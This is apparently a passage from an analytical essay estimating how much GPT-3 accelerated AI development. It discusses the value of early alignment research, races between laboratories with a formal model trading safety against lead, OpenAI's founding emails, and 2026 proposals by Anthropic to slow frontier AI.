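The critic thought that large language models would always arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to attract the investment that leads to it. In that case *d* is 13 months, and an early GPT-3 could not have gained any useful time, however little the earlier research was worth. If *d* is seven months, it gained time as long as the earlier research was worth less than about 46% as much as the later research.

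*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research before GPT-3 was worth very little because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. Instead, they wrote theory, argued on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. The essay says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a leader in theoretical work on AI safety, has since admitted that its efforts failed. It also calls Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine learns what a person wants by acting alongside them, mostly irrelevant to modern AI. It adds that some of the old theories may have done harm by teaching researchers misleading ideas that they had no experiments to correct.

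But the essay also cites RLHF as one of alignment's great successes, and Christiano and Irving did much of that work before GPT-3. This is evidence against the view that research from that period had almost no value, especially as Christiano's first successful version, in 2017, used no language model. The language models they tried it on afterwards were much smaller than GPT-3. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. By that standard, research on GPT-3 was also early, and having GPT-3 to work with may have made less difference than the essay implies.

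*Against “argument from overhang risk”* identifies a related weak point, which is that extra time with today's models helps only if the lessons still apply to dangerous models. People disagree more about this than about anything else in the argument. If the lessons do not apply, *w* is close to 1, because research with GPT-3 was hardly better than research without it, and the early start lost nearly as much time as it sped up AI by.

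The public and governments also needed to prepare. Another participant in the 2023 debate was reassured that people were discussing the risks of AI more seriously now that they could use it. A counterargument was that some chatbot would have alarmed the public anyway, at about the same distance from AGI, so OpenAI deserved no credit. The participant accepted this but thought Google was only about six months from releasing its own chatbots. If ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 had been released over a longer period than four months, people might have got used to each one without noticing how fast AI was improving.

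## What the estimate implies about races between laboratories

People who build a dangerous technology often say they make little difference, because someone else would soon build it if they held back. GPT-3 is a test case for the factual premise of this replaceability argument, that a substitute is close behind. The central estimate is that without GPT-3, the first comparable model would have come 16 to 20 months later.

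OpenAI began with a version of this argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and other emails from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's posts responding to him. Both sides had an interest in which emails became public, but they wrote them before they knew how the contest with Google would go.

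### Why a rival might have built it anyway

The case that large language models were inevitable is strongest on the ingredients needed to build them. By early 2020 Google had nearly all of these, and people at both Google and DeepMind already wanted larger models. On this view, OpenAI was the first of several laboratories that were going to build large language models.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby leans towards the broader claim that a race between laboratories was bound to come. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best researchers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. That hope ended when Musk helped found OpenAI after attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board.

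But a race can be inevitable without its starting date being inevitable, and Mallaby's own history includes several chance events. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but lost it to Google. If he had succeeded, he would have had less reason to found a competitor, and the race might have started later, among different laboratories. Hostile governments have also limited nuclear weapons by treaty, so rivalry alone does not make restraint impossible.

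### Why OpenAI may still have made the difference

Google had the means to build GPT-3 but did not build it. If Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities is right that Google and DeepMind lacked only the insight that scaling would work, GPT-3 gave them that insight, which is one reason comparable models followed so soon.

Gopher came soon after the GPT-3 paper partly because GPT-3 existed, which weakens any defence of the replaceability argument that relies on the actual dates.

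The argument is also stronger for some laboratories than for others. The table uses the central estimates to show when the first GPT-3-class model would have appeared if particular laboratories had chosen not to build one.

| Who holds back | First GPT-3-class model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | October 2019 to February 2020 | None |
| DeepMind only | October 2019 to February 2020 | None |
| OpenAI only | June 2021 | 16 to 20 months |
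| OpenAI and DeepMind | November 2021 to February 2022 | 21 to 28 months |

Holding back at DeepMind alone would not have delayed the first such model, because OpenAI already had one. Holding back at OpenAI would have delayed it, and if DeepMind had also held back, the delay would have grown by another five to eight months. DeepMind's choice therefore mattered only if OpenAI also held back. A laboratory that considers its own decision while treating the others' as fixed will tend to find that it makes little difference, even when the laboratories' decisions together make a large one.

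The premise therefore holds in part, since someone else would very probably have built the model, but more than a year later. Whether that excuses OpenAI depends on how much the delay would have mattered, and people who disagree about the value of early safety research will judge that differently.

### Building the model and telling people about it

Training GPT-3 gave OpenAI its lead. Its decision to publicise the model helped rivals, who gained only by hearing about it, whether from the paper or from rumours that OpenAI could not fully control.

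The leading laboratories benefited mainly from learning that a very large model worked, while smaller groups also needed details of how to build one. OpenAI's paper gave the model's settings, such as the number and width of its layers, and Cottier estimates that knowing all of them saves about 8% of the computing cost of replicating the model (90% interval 1% to 20%). EleutherAI, an independent collective that tried and failed to replicate GPT-3, used the settings in the paper and saved perhaps a month. OpenAI kept its training software private, and Cottier thinks the shortage of public software delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

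Google and DeepMind already had engineers who could work out GPT-3's settings themselves. If OpenAI had published the model's test scores without the settings, it would have slowed EleutherAI a little and DeepMind hardly at all. To avoid speeding up its main rivals, OpenAI would have had to hide the result.

Working in secret would have been difficult for OpenAI, because it needed publicity to hire people. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer.

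Cottier doubts that developers are "really in a race to publish", and the dates support him in this case. If OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3, the first public news of a comparable model would probably have come more than a year after the GPT-3 paper did, so OpenAI could have waited most of another year with little risk of losing the credit. OpenAI could not have known this, because DeepMind said nothing about its own work.

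### OpenAI expected Google to win

Musk was afraid of DeepMind before OpenAI had published much. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its chance of building a human-like mind within two or three years was probably above 10%. He also said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is a sensible rule for a company trying to survive, but it means his forecasts were deliberately pessimistic.

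The founders had reasons for the fear. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. On 31 January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. The same day, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete. He added that if OpenAI kept publishing openly, it might be helping Google "for free".

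Within about two years of those emails, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and Google had not trained a comparable model. Musk and Karpathy were right about Google's resources but wrong to assume that Google would use them to train one. Karpathy guessed that DeepMind alone might be spending half a billion dollars a year, before computing costs. By Cottier's estimate, all the computing for GPT-3 cost about a tenth of that. Google's advantage in chips was also smaller than it looked from outside, because many projects shared the chips. Sutskever had heard in 2017 that Google Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's allocation.

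Karpathy's warning that OpenAI would give Google free help was closer to the truth. He expected Google to copy published algorithms, but Google and DeepMind seem to have learned from OpenAI mostly that scaling worked, and by then OpenAI could compete with them.

OpenAI did not foresee its own bet either. In a reply to Musk on 31 January 2018, Greg Brockman described the company's "credible path" as self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, as they had in Go and the video game Dota 2. He did not mention language models, although OpenAI released the first GPT later that year. The released emails are a selection, with passages blacked out, so others may have discussed language. Even so, it is hard to argue that a large language model was the obvious next step for everyone when OpenAI was describing a different plan two years before it took that step.

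OpenAI's founders set out to stop Google from winning a race. Their fear of Google had consequences even where it was mistaken, because they created a competitor that later pushed Google to go faster. In November 2015 Musk insisted that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, DeepMind did not welcome the competition, and Altman heard that it was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits.

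### How a lead affects caution

Laboratories in a race may cut corners on safety, and how much they cut depends on how far ahead they think they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

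Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. Musk was near 1 when he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Brockman was nearer 0 when he said that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

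Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is safe from being overtaken as long as the second team gains nothing by trying, and the highest safety level at which that is true is:

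*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the same lead allows a level of 0.6. With no lead, the front-runner takes no precautions.

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. If they don't know any team's capability, including their own, they all take the same level of risk. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

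| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues did not expect. This information reassures a team that is far ahead but frightens a team whose rival is close, and on average the second effect is larger. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, full information is safer than private information.

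OpenAI's two most important releases, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, fit the formula fairly well if Δ is the lead that OpenAI believed it had. Its real lead with GPT-3 was about a year, but it worried that someone might publish within months. With better information, it could have waited longer. In November 2022 the rumour about Anthropic suggested that OpenAI's lead was gone, and Altman rushed to release ChatGPT. The model does not account for the possibility that such a rumour is false.

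The model also fixes each team's capability at the start, so a leader cannot speed up its rivals by showing them what works. GPT-3 seems to have done that, so a leader loses part of its lead by announcing it. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, whereas Google had passed GPT-3 with PaLM within two years. The formula is best used to predict the direction of an effect rather than its size, since nobody has measured enmity or safety levels in a real laboratory.

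### The same argument in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to slow down. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. The acceleration from GPT-3, at 16 to 20 months, falls within that range.

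Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, the time that GPT-3 removed in 2020 would have been of little use then. But GPT-3 probably made later models arrive somewhat earlier too. On the rough estimate of seven months, between 30% and 60% of a one-to-two-year slowdown would go to restoring the time that GPT-3 removed.

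A single laboratory could not bring an advance forward by a year or two today. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from 30 November 2026, Amodei puts the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. By comparison, OpenAI was ten to fourteen months ahead of DeepMind with GPT-3. The research group METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a three-month lead now represents roughly as much progress as a six-month lead did then.

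When leads are shorter, a laboratory risks more by being cautious. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for months with no measurable loss. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's own account is an example of the race model's basic tradeoff between speed and safety, though it flatters the company.

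Anthropic has since promised smaller steps. It postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly small. If, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level, the waits would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay Amodei asked for. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot check whether the training delay happened, since only Anthropic saw the original schedule. Amodei's first proposed step, to give outside evaluators employee-level access, is meant to solve that problem.

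The replaceability argument now usually concerns China. Amodei writes that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an earlier essay by Amodei as a flat claim that others will go ahead regardless.

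ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests this premise much as Gopher's dates test it for GPT-3. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Chinese laboratories follow by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven methods, and reading what American researchers publish. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

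DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, and without the paper it would have finished about 13 months after that date. These figures match ChinaTalk's only by coincidence, and both pairs are rough, but in each case the follower's lag was about half what it would have been alone. In 2026, as in 2020, anyone who uses only a rival's current lag to predict what it would do if the leader stopped will overestimate how fast the rival would progress.

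Amodei accepts part of this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that his strategy of setting an example on safety works best for a laboratory in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is persuading others to race to superintelligence as well as to be careful, and that this is a bad bargain if its standards of care are too low.

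GPT-3's history is a limited guide to races between laboratories today. Cottier counted three leading developers of language models in 2022, two of which belonged to the same parent company. In 2020 their managers still doubted that a giant model was worth the money, but no large company doubts it now. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, roughly 1,650 times Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's computing bill. A laboratory that held back in 2019 could have hoped that its rivals would miss the opportunity. Rivals no longer need an example to convince them, so a laboratory that holds back today can expect one of similar strength to reach the same point within months.

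So "someone else soon will" describes a single American company's position in 2026 better than it described OpenAI's. It does not reliably predict what would happen if all the leading companies slowed down together, since most of the others follow them. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's first essay. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would at least let each learn something about the other's accidents.
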